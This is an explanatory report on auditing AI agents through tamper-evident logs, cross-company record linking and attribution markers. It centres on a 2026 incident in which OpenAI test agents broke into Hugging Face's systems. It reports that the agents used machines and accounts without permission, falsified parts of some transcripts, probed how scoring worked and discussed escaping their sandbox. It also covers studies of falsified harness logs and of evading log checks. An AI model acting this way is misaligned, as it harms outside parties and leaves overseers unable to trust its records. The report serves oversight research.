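These methods have been tested longest on the web. A certificate is a digital document that ties a website's name to a cryptographic key, and a browser uses it to check that it has reached the real site. Certificate authorities issue these documents. In 2011 hackers broke into one authority, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The break-in prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. According to its home page, more than 2.5 billion certificates have been logged since 2013, and different organisations in different jurisdictions should run the logs.

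| Party | Role for certificates | Possible counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Issues certificates and submits them to the logs | The furniture maker, which writes the entries |
| Log operator | Keeps a Merkle tree and gives a signed promise to add each certificate, usually within 24 hours | An outside log-keeper |
| Monitor | Checks that the logs only grow, and alerts website owners to new certificates in their name | An auditor with access to the entries |
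| Browser | Rejects certificates that lack enough signed promises | A supplier or bank that refuses unlogged orders |

Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that logs every certificate it issues, have all run logs, and anyone can run a monitor. According to Certificate Transparency's guide, Chrome and Safari require signed promises from at least two logs, so an authority that skipped the logs would be issuing certificates that don't work for many visitors.

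In 2015, the system helped Google detect a certificate it had not requested. On 14 September, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued a preliminary certificate for google.com. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the public logs. Symantec said the certificate came from an internal test.

Symantec then investigated itself and reported 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. According to Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. It had better access to its records than anyone else, but its first count was too low by a factor of more than 100. Nothing in Sleevi's account suggests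 that Symantec lied. A company can miss its own mistakes even when it looks for them, so outside checks are useful even if the company is honest.

Google could also punish Symantec. It announced that certificates Symantec issued from June 2016 might trigger warnings in Google's products unless they met Chrome's logging policy, and it demanded an explanation of each failure and an outside security audit. In Bovens's terms, Google was a forum with power over the actor, Symantec. But Google was also the victim, a log operator and the maker of a leading browser, so the case doesn't show that a scattered group of smaller organisations would have done as well.

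Ten years later, nobody noticed a similar problem for a year and a half. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs to look up website names. Anyone could have seen them in the logs. Cloudflare operates logs and sells alerts about this kind of error, yet it learned of the certificates only when outsiders reported them, and it misfiled the first two reports. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare says it "failed three times." Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, its filters let through more notices than staff could review, and because there were so many notices, it had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

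The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but the discovery was partly luck. Unlike browsers, most software that uses this kind of lookup service doesn't require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have issued these without submitting them to any log.

Engineers are redesigning the system to make logging part of issuing a certificate and to reduce its overhead as certificates become shorter-lived and move to larger, quantum-resistant signatures. Today an authority signs a certificate and then logs it. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) specify the new design in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a July draft, and transparency.dev sums it up as "Log first, then sign". The authority adds the certificate to its own log, signs the root, and collects further signatures from witnesses and from organisations that keep copies of the log. The certificate then carries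 proof that it is in the log. Chrome plans to rely on this design for quantum-resistant certificates, and Clements (2026) said in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome would take applications for test cosigners from July.

An agent could likewise log each action before taking it. If the bank refused any payment that arrived without proof of a log entry, the furniture maker could not pay first and decide later what to record. This would work only with services that required proof, and the entry could still give a false reason for the payment.

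The system is also hard to copy because agent logs contain private information, such as prices, customers and messages. Google could search the certificate logs for its own name because certificates are public. A witness that receives only the roots of an agent log can't detect that an order for 2,000 boards is unusual. Someone with permission still has to read the entries, and Cloudflare's experience suggests that even a motivated expert may not read them.

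### Agent logs in 2026 and what they cost

*Auditable Agents* tests whether protected records would slow agents down. Nian and colleagues use Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools. Before each tool call, Aegis scans the request, applies the operator's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, this whole process took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

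Most of that time is spent on checking rather than record-keeping. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a median of about 48 microseconds for adding an entry to a hash-chained log, less than a hundredth of the Aegis figure. Each entry is 512 bytes, so a thousand-entry run produces about half a megabyte.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) deals with agents that people run on their own computers, where no company is in a position to keep a log for them. Zhang argues that these people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what an agent does on their hardware, and built a program, PunkGo, that keeps one in a Merkle tree. Agents have to submit each action to PunkGo, which checks it against the agent's permissions before adding it to the log.

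| Measurement | Median time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained entry | 0.048 ms | Adding the entry to the log |
| PunkGo | 0.7 to 1.3 ms | Permission check, storage and updating the tree |
| Aegis | 8.3 ms | Scanning, rules, communication and a signed record |

PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second, which is ample for one person's agents. A proof of inclusion in a log of 10,000 entries takes the expected 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Producing the proof took 19 milliseconds because the current software first loads every hash in the log, which Merkle trees don't require. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries for the same reason.

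In one test, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and edited a stored entry directly, and the proof for that entry then failed against the original root. But PunkGo protects the log from the agent, not from the owner of the computer. Someone with full control of the machine can stop the program, change the database and rebuild the tree. Sending roots to an outside party would help, but Zhang has not built that yet. PunkGo can therefore show users what their agents submitted, but a bank in dispute with one of those users would have little reason to trust the record. If the furniture maker installed it, the company's own administrators could still rewrite the purchasing agent's log.

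*halo-record* is the only one of the three that already offers an outside witness. To protect privacy, it keeps a hash and a redacted summary of each tool call's inputs instead of the sensitive text. An investigator would need to find the original text elsewhere and could use the hash only to check that it matches. Kuan told Help Net Security that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

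### Entries that were missing or false from the start

None of these methods proves that the software logged an action, or that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Zhang says that PunkGo records what agents claim to have done. PunkGo also leaves refused requests out of the permanent log by default. In one of Zhang's tests, it blocked an agent's five attempts to exceed its permissions but recorded none of them, though an auditor might have wanted to know about them.

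A log can also be intact and accurate but lack a field the auditor needs. Nian and colleagues prove that if no entry records a fact that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent broke the rule. If the furniture maker requires a manager's approval above €5,000 but its software doesn't log approvals, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, even if a Merkle tree shows that the log is intact.

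In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would reveal false entries written by the harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and normally also writes the log. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in the other half it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

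This can happen without intent to deceive. When the model sent several tool calls at once in SWE-agent, another coding agent, the harness rejected the message and saved neither the message nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each log looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

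Careful reading was a poor substitute. The team altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to find the altered logs. The best model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

A second, independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program outside the harness, where it recorded all traffic to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file that changed. They then compared the two records, treating anything missing from the harness's log as an omission and anything missing from the outside record as an invention or a change. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An AI model that knew the rules found one way to evade them, by repeating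 a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. A one-line change to the rules then stopped all 50 of its further attempts.

In the hardest case, the harness falsified what the model saw as well as its own log. It changed failed software tests to passes before the model saw them, so the traffic to the model contained the same false results as the log. The record of processes still exposed the change, because the operating system had recorded that the tests failed. For the purchasing agent, the bank's records would provide the same check. If the company's software falsely reported a refused payment to the model and in the log, the bank could show that it had paid.

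The coding tasks in these experiments lasted no more than seven minutes. The method also assumes that whoever runs the second logging program is honest. If the furniture maker ran it, the company could falsify both records. The researchers therefore also retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 exchanges, which the operator could not alter, and every copy matched the outside record exactly. An auditor could make this check on the timber order only if the provider still had its copy.

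## Can separate records be joined into one account of what an agent did?

By January, an auditor looking into the timber order could have evidence from five companies. The supplier has order 88213 for 2,000 boards. The bank has a payment of €46,400 under its own reference. The logistics firm has a request for a quote that mentions neither the order number nor the bank's reference. The furniture maker has its log, and the model provider may have only billing figures left for that morning. The auditor could patiently match these by hand, because there was only one order and the amount is unusual. If the agent had placed forty orders that week, some split among suppliers, the matching would take much longer and could go wrong.

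### An identifier that travels with the request

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and each service record their own part of a job. Every request includes a shared identifier, either in the header of a web request or in the token that carries the agent's permission, and each party copies it into its records. Nobody has to watch the whole job, because an auditor can join the parts afterwards by collecting every record with the same identifier.

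Each record also points to the record that led to it and names both the party that acted and the party it acted for. There are four types. In the timber case, all of them would carry the identifier restock-1187:

| Record type | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | The buyer tells the agent to order 2,000 oak boards |
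| Action | What the agent does to an outside system | The agent orders the boards, then tells the bank to pay €46,400 |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another, with its limits | The agent lets the logistics firm's agent quote for haulage until 6 p.m. |
| Authorisation transition | Any change in what the agent may do, from the first grant to expiry | The head of procurement grants permission P-2071, with a limit of €5,000 per order |

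The supplier adds a record of the order and the bank adds a record of the payment, each based on the request it received rather than on the agent's description of it.

Together, the records show two things that no single record could. The buyer typed 2,000, so the agent followed its instruction. Nobody had raised the €5,000 limit, so the agent had no authority to place the order.

The fourth record type is needed because permissions can change during a job. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a buyer who cuts a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A copy of the original permission would make that purchase look proper, so an auditor needs to know which limit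 was in force when the agent closed the deal.

Delegation records are easy to leave out. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, warns against logs in which a lead agent only summarises what its sub-agents did. For example, an entry reading "haulier chosen" would not show who chose the haulier or with what authority. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, has room in its log entries for who delegated to whom but does not record this yet.

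The only record of what the buyer typed still comes from the furniture maker. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an independent auditing service to sign the records and register them in an append-only log before they leave the company's systems. The figure of 2,000 would then be on record before anyone had a reason to change it. They accept that their design does not deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the parties.

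### How far the proposal has got

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, by two authors from Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, was first published in May 2026. The current version dates from 7 September and expires on 11 March 2027. It drops "AI" from the title and presents the design as useful for other complex automated work too. It also adds an example in which a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight, that agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and the agency's agent contacts an airline's. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and can't tell which of the three companies' agents was at fault without linked records.

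The proposal is a personal draft that no IETF working group has adopted, and its field names are placeholders. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form such a group, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. Work on the draft has continued, with a revision in September, but nobody can yet buy a banking system, or an ordering system for a timber supplier, that follows the design.

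The identifier would also have to reach older systems. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, replied to the authors' announcement on an IETF mailing list by asking for guidance on chains in which some steps don't use OAuth. Many services still recognise a customer by a browser cookie or a fixed password for software. If the bank did this, it would never receive the token carrying the identifier.

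### When nothing links the records

A shared identifier works only if the operator passes it on, and operators that never adopted the scheme or want to stay hidden won't. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, study what an outsider can do without one. The victim of a harmful agent sees its messages, orders or network traffic, but these don't show which model provider or customer account the agent uses. The provider sees the account and the text sent to the model, but not what the agent does in the outside world. Neither alone can link the agent's actions to the account. In July 2026, two companies had to match their evidence before they could explain a single intrusion.

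The remedy is to put a marker in something the agent will read. Suppose an unknown agent floods the timber supplier with fake orders. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, has the supplier include an unusual reference code in its next reply. The agent's software passes the reply to the model, so the code appears in the model provider's logs. The authority then asks each likely provider to search its logs for the code, within a short period around the time of the reply. A provider that finds it can identify the account and warn or suspend the customer, without showing the authority anyone else's data.

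A random code is enough if the operator isn't trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code that reached the model. Codes in visible text reached it most reliably, while software that cleans up web pages often removed hidden ones.

Rewording destroys an exact code, so for operators that do want to hide, the team used combinations of ordinary properties, such as the tone of a message or the layout of a page. The authority chooses a few properties in secret, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them. With five properties, the results were:

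| Setting | Test material | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Synthetic chats between an agent and a person | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web | Real web pages, as a data-collecting agent would read them | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking | An agent attempting 15 security puzzles | 96.4% | 3.6% |

At the rate in the last column, the web settings would flag about 1,060 innocent sessions along with the right one if 10,000 sessions were active during the search period. A stricter rule, requiring six matches out of seven properties, cuts false matches to 0.23%, or about 23 sessions, but finds only 76.7% of marked pages. Either way, the provider gets a list of leads to investigate, as Chocron and colleagues describe it, and no one should lose an account because of a match alone. The hacking figure is rough because it is based on 150 unmarked sessions. In the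 web and hacking tests, the marked items were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

Deliberate interference lowers the share of marked conversations that are found. That share fell to 83.1% when software rephrased everything the agent read. An operator with detailed knowledge of the scheme could reduce it to 19.2%, although related tests showed that this kind of interference also removed information the agent needed.

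The method depends on a cooperative provider. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, keeps its logs for a while and answers authorised requests. Under a zero-retention contract there may be no text to search, and an operator that runs a model on its own hardware has no provider. The authority must also reach the agent while it is still active. The timber order was over by the time anyone noticed the problem, but the supplier may have left a marker by accident, because any passage long and distinctive enough to be unique in the search period will do. An investigator could search for the message in which the supplier asked for confirmation of the quantity, if the provider had not yet deleted its copy.

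### One surviving record or the whole account

Both methods need the records to exist when someone asks for them. Suppose the account of the timber order has three parts. The furniture maker holds the instruction, the supplier holds the order and the bank holds the payment. Each has a 0.7 chance (an invented figure) of still having a usable record, independently of the others. Then:

- The chance that at least one record survives is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.
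- The chance that all three survive is 0.7³ = 0.343.

If one party with the same reliability kept the whole log, it would have a 70% chance of producing everything and a 30% chance of producing nothing. Dividing the log among three parties cuts the risk of losing everything to 2.7%, but it also roughly halves the chance of a full account.

The relevant figure depends on the question being asked. The supplier can sue for payment with its own record of the order. The furniture maker's insurer also needs the record of the instruction, to tell a staff error from a software fault.

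Overlapping records raise the second figure. Suppose the furniture maker also keeps a copy of the supplier's part, the supplier keeps a copy of the bank's, and the bank keeps a copy of the furniture maker's. Any two of them now hold all three parts between them, so a full account survives if at least two parties kept their records:

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

One option in the September draft could produce this kind of overlap. Each agent would keep its own store of records and send copies to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over the connection they already use. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this places more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would.

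Shared infrastructure lowers the chance that at least one record survives. Suppose all three parties rent storage from one cloud company, and there is a 0.1 chance that a fault there destroys all their records at once. Each party's overall chance of keeping its record stays at 0.7 if the record survives every other risk with probability 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.778. The chance that at least one record survives is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.222³) = 0.890, so the risk of losing everything rises from 2.7% to 11%. The chance of a full account also rises, to 0.9 × 0.778³ = 0.423, because more of the losses happen together. If the three records always survived or failed together, both chances would be 0.7, the same as for one keeper.

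| Arrangement | At least one record survives | A full account survives |
|---|---|---|
| One keeper with the whole log | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Three parties, each with its own part | 0.973 | 0.343 |
| The same, with shared storage | 0.890 | 0.423 |
| Three parties, each also with one other part | 0.973 | 0.784 |
| Three parties, each with all three parts | 0.973 | 0.973 |

The bottom row looks best, but it gives the supplier and the bank a full copy of the furniture maker's instructions.

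These figures also hold only if the auditor can match the records that survive. If the identifier has a 0.9 chance of surviving each of two handovers, the chance of a full and joined account under the second arrangement falls from 0.343 to 0.278. Many companies would struggle to trace actions even within their own systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. If three organisations each had an independent 28% chance of doing so, all three would succeed about 2% of the time.

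The odds of assembling a full account fall further over time, because every essential record must still exist, and the one with the shortest retention period sets the limit. If the logistics firm deletes its requests after 60 days, the explanation for the full lorries is lost, even though the bank keeps its payment records for much longer.

### Different clocks and formats

Suppose the supplier's clock runs four seconds fast. At 09:41:10 by that clock, the supplier's system asks the agent to confirm the quantity. The furniture maker's log shows the agent confirming at 09:41:08. An auditor who sorted the entries by time would conclude that the agent confirmed before receiving the request.

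One solution is to tolerate small differences in timing. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) allows a fixed margin for clock errors and delivery delays when checking the order of steps. Chocron and colleagues widen their search period for the same reason, although a longer period takes in more innocent sessions.

A better solution is to rely less on clocks and link records by hash. If the agent's confirmation contains the hash of the supplier's question, the confirmation must have come later, whatever the clocks show. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses this kind of link between companies. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's record includes the hash of the matching entry in the first agent's log. The hash ties the record to that particular entry, whereas anyone can attach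 an identifier such as restock-1187 to the wrong record.

Formats are a harder problem because they require agreement. Sharif's log format, revised in August, competes with *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), which defines five audit types, while Kühlewind and Birkholz define four record types. All three are drafts submitted to the IETF. Reid and colleagues note that the tools of large vendors such as Microsoft, AWS and Google may not work together either, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting their identity systems.

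Software can translate field names fairly easily, but the same word may mean different things to two companies. For an order of 2,000 boards, the supplier might record a quantity of 20 because it sells them in packs of 100, while the furniture maker records 2,000. "Order placed" could mean that the agent sent the order or that the supplier accepted it. Reid and colleagues propose that companies that share a marketplace agree on the meaning of such terms in advance.

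Well-organised fields make it much easier for an investigator to find the relevant events in a log. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and then searched for them. A text search for delegations returned 13 events and one for safety checks returned 79 matches, with only one relevant result in each case. Searching by field returned only the relevant event both times. They chose the questions themselves and compared their system with very plain logs, so its advantage over a mature commercial product would probably be smaller.

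### Missing and conflicting records

A company can refuse to hand over its records, or it may never have made any. Under *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, the organisation that receives a request logs only the actions it allows. If the supplier had used that design and refused an earlier order for 20,000 boards, its log would have no record of the attempt, and the auditor would miss a sign that the agent was malfunctioning.

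Reid and colleagues would use the rules of a shared marketplace to prevent such gaps. Every agent would need an identity that others can trace to a real organisation, and each participant would sign the records of its own agents' actions. All participants would rely on a log that shows tampering. A marketplace can exclude members that don't comply, whereas an auditor dealing with a stranger on the open internet would need a court or a regulator.

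Bindschaedler and colleagues publish log fingerprints on a public blockchain so that companies can check each other's logs without having agreed on a witness. They project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. But a fingerprint can't replace entries that a company has lost or withheld.

Records can also contradict each other. Suppose the supplier's log shows the agent confirming 2,000 boards, and the furniture maker's log has no confirmation. If the agent signed its message, the supplier can settle the matter by producing it. If it didn't, either company could be at fault. The €46,400 in the bank's record pays for exactly 2,000 boards at €23.20 each. This supports the supplier's figure but doesn't show whether anyone asked the agent to check the quantity.

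Laws and colleagues worked out how much an auditor can prove in such cases. In their system, a job passes along a chain of agents run by different organisations. Each agent signs its message, includes the hash of the previous one and hands the whole history to the next agent. If an agent signs two different messages for the same step, the two signatures prove it misbehaved. But if a receiver reports that a message failed its check, the auditor can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is making a false accusation, so it names both. To settle which one was at fault, the system would need a trusted third party to observe every exchange, and it was designed to avoid having such a central observer.

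Valid signatures don't rule out bad conduct, because an agent can follow the protocol and still give a wrong answer. To catch such cases, the auditor uses a language model to read the joined history and name a culprit. In tests, the auditor as a whole blamed the right agent for 98% of attacks. However, the model is told to assume that an attack has happened and that at most one agent is responsible. The figure therefore shows how well the auditor picks a culprit after an attack, but is much weaker evidence of how often it would accuse an agent after an honest mistake. The researchers also assume that malicious agents don't work together.

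Companies may also have a legitimate reason not to link their records, because an identifier that lets an auditor follow a job from company to company also lets the companies follow it. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that such an identifier can reveal how large a job is, how it is organised and who took part in earlier steps. The supplier could learn which haulier the furniture maker uses, and the history in Laws and colleagues' system would also show the supplier the haulier's quote.

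Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain of earlier participants with a meaningless code at the company's boundary. Only the side where the job began would keep the key to the code. In the timber case, that is the furniture maker, so the auditor would again depend on the company under investigation to connect the records. They also suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The supplier then couldn't trace the job, and the furniture maker wouldn't control the investigation, but the companies would have to agree on the auditor before anything went wrong.

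## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about who held the records?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. The two companies had no shared identifier and no agreed auditor. OpenAI was both the agents' operator and their model provider, so it held their instructions, their reasoning and a record of their actions. Hugging Face, like the timber supplier or the bank, saw only what reached its own systems. The agents lost their access on 13 July, and the two companies took another week to discover that they were investigating the same event.

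### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its own automated monitoring detected the intrusion and how the company analysed more than 17,000 logged events. The company had informed law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose it was, or whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on one that anybody can download.

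The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the other side of the timeline:

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access | Holds the agents' records but has not connected them with Hugging Face |
| 16 | Publishes its disclosure | Has no idea that its agents were involved |
| 17 | Receives an enquiry from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
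| 19 | Still does not know whose agents they were | Receives an alert about its own internal systems and starts stopping the test |
| 20 | Confirms that the two companies' evidence matches | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored, and makes contact |
| 21 | Has an answer to the question it left open on the 16th | Discloses its agents' role |

Holding a record can be of little use. On 17 July, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim while its own storage contained the evidence that it was the source.

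On 20 July, three details linked OpenAI's records to Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because its own investigation showed that an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the address of one of OpenAI's internal servers and the name of an account where the agents had been storing files, which belonged to a user of a third company. A credential is a long string that few people know, so finding the same one in both sets of records is strong evidence of a link. The credentials worked much like the distinctive codes that Chocron and colleagues propose planting, although nobody had planned to use them that way.

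OpenAI could have looked earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a security test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take an internal system offline, but the company resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time what the messages between agents meant, and that in hindsight some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

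OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That may be right, but it is the company's own estimate, made after the event.

For that week in July, Hugging Face knew that something was wrong but could only shut the agents out of its own systems, while OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know that it should. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin shutting down the test, and by 25 July it had halted all use of the main model involved. OpenAI's response supports the fourth premise of the case for one keeper, that whoever holds the record can also stop the agent. But the earlier delay shows a gap in that case, because the holder has to read the record before it knows to act.

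### Evidence on machines that neither company owned

Hugging Face later published a much fuller reconstruction. The company recovered about 17,600 actions, sorted them into about 6,280 groups and dated them between 9 and 13 July. Willison (2026) linked to the reconstruction on 28 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

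Hugging Face could not have reconstructed all of the agents' activity from its own logs. Some of it ran through a machine that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was renting, and the agents had left logs there. Hugging Face retrieved part of those logs while stopping the intrusion, then compared them with its own platform's records. The reconstruction begins two days before the date OpenAI gives for the first compromise of Hugging Face's systems, so the early part presumably depends on the recovered logs.

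OpenAI's breakthrough also came from outside its own systems. The credentials that led it to Hugging Face were in files preserved from the third company's account. Between them, the evidence was in at least four places:

| Where the records were | What they held | What they could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform | Requests and activity on its own systems | That an intrusion had happened and what it reached |
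| The Modal customer's machine | Logs the agents left behind | The order of many of the agents' actions |
| The account at the third company | Files the agents stored there | That the two investigations concerned one event |
| OpenAI's systems | Instructions, reasoning, actions and messages between agents | Which models were involved and why the agents acted |

Scattered records helped here, but by luck. Hugging Face describes retrieving the logs during its response, not requesting them under a standing agreement, and an agent that cleaned up after itself could have left no records. The probability calculations for the timber order assumed redundancy. In this case it existed only because the agents used other people's machines without permission, which no sensible design would rely on.

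The fuller record also changed the explanation for the intrusion. Based on the actions it could see, Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to cheat on their test by stealing the solutions. Investigators who later read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked. The difference has little bearing on Hugging Face's losses, but it affects how to prevent a repeat, since hiding the solutions would not remove the motive. A court or regulator with only Hugging Face's records could have reached a reasonable but mistaken view of why the intrusion happened.

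Investigators also needed a way to analyse the logs they had. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack data. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs on its own systems. A smaller company with the same records might not have had the hardware or staff to do this.

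### An outside investigation on the operator's terms

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let in outside investigators. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other.

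What the team could conclude depended heavily on how much OpenAI had handed over by each visit:

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 280 | Too unclear how OpenAI had selected them for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set held a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board |

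The 30% figure came from a simple test that other auditors could copy. The team drew a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and got roughly 30%. When the team ran the test again on the final set, with 100 messages, it found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one.

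OpenAI had assembled the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a natural way to begin an internal investigation but would favour agents whose part in the attack was already obvious. The final set came from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board during the period. METR found no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, and the test would have exposed many missing transcripts. The test compared one record with another, much as Dai and colleagues did with coding agents, but OpenAI supplied both records. It would not have detected an agent whose messages and transcript were both missing.

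The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated, always on a small scale. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, which an audit log needs to establish the order of events. OpenAI held all the records but told the team that it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. When OpenAI looked up 20 exact timestamps as a check, the estimates were within seconds or a few minutes. In stretches with few known timestamps, some estimates could be off by hours.

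OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the team read was from 7 July or later. The team could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. On 3 August the team proposed a broader set of records, but OpenAI chose to go ahead with what it had already provided because the full set would take much longer. OpenAI later supplied most of what a revised proposal asked for. The team spoke with nine researchers but could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

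OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to take the investigators' word for this, but the investigators are better placed to judge than anyone else outside the company, and they could have chosen not to say it.

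OpenAI controlled the records that METR examined. There was so much text that METR had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the incident. The investigators caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that the agents had misled them. METR says it took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also depends on good relations with AI companies. It admits that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

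The investigation's largest limit was its choice of questions. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven, covering which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. The scope excluded when OpenAI learned of the problem, how well it responded and whether its safeguards were adequate. The investigation therefore looked closely at the agents' conduct but hardly examined that of OpenAI, the actor in Bovens's terms. It gave the public a far better account of the incident than OpenAI's word alone would have, but it was not designed to make OpenAI answer for the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

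### The German wiki and the Senate's questions

A second set of records was public the whole time. From late May, agents posted thousands of messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone could edit. An independent group that Fortune (2026) identifies as the Nightingale collective attributed more than 15,000 edits to them. The agents used 3,700 different names for themselves, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

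According to Willison's timeline, the agents began posting links on the wiki on 24 May, and a human moderator was deleting them as spam by 2 June. But the moderator couldn't tell from the page which company, if any, was responsible. A name containing "OpenAI" proves little, since anyone can type one. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a short burst on 1 and 2 July, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down. The public learned of the incident in September.

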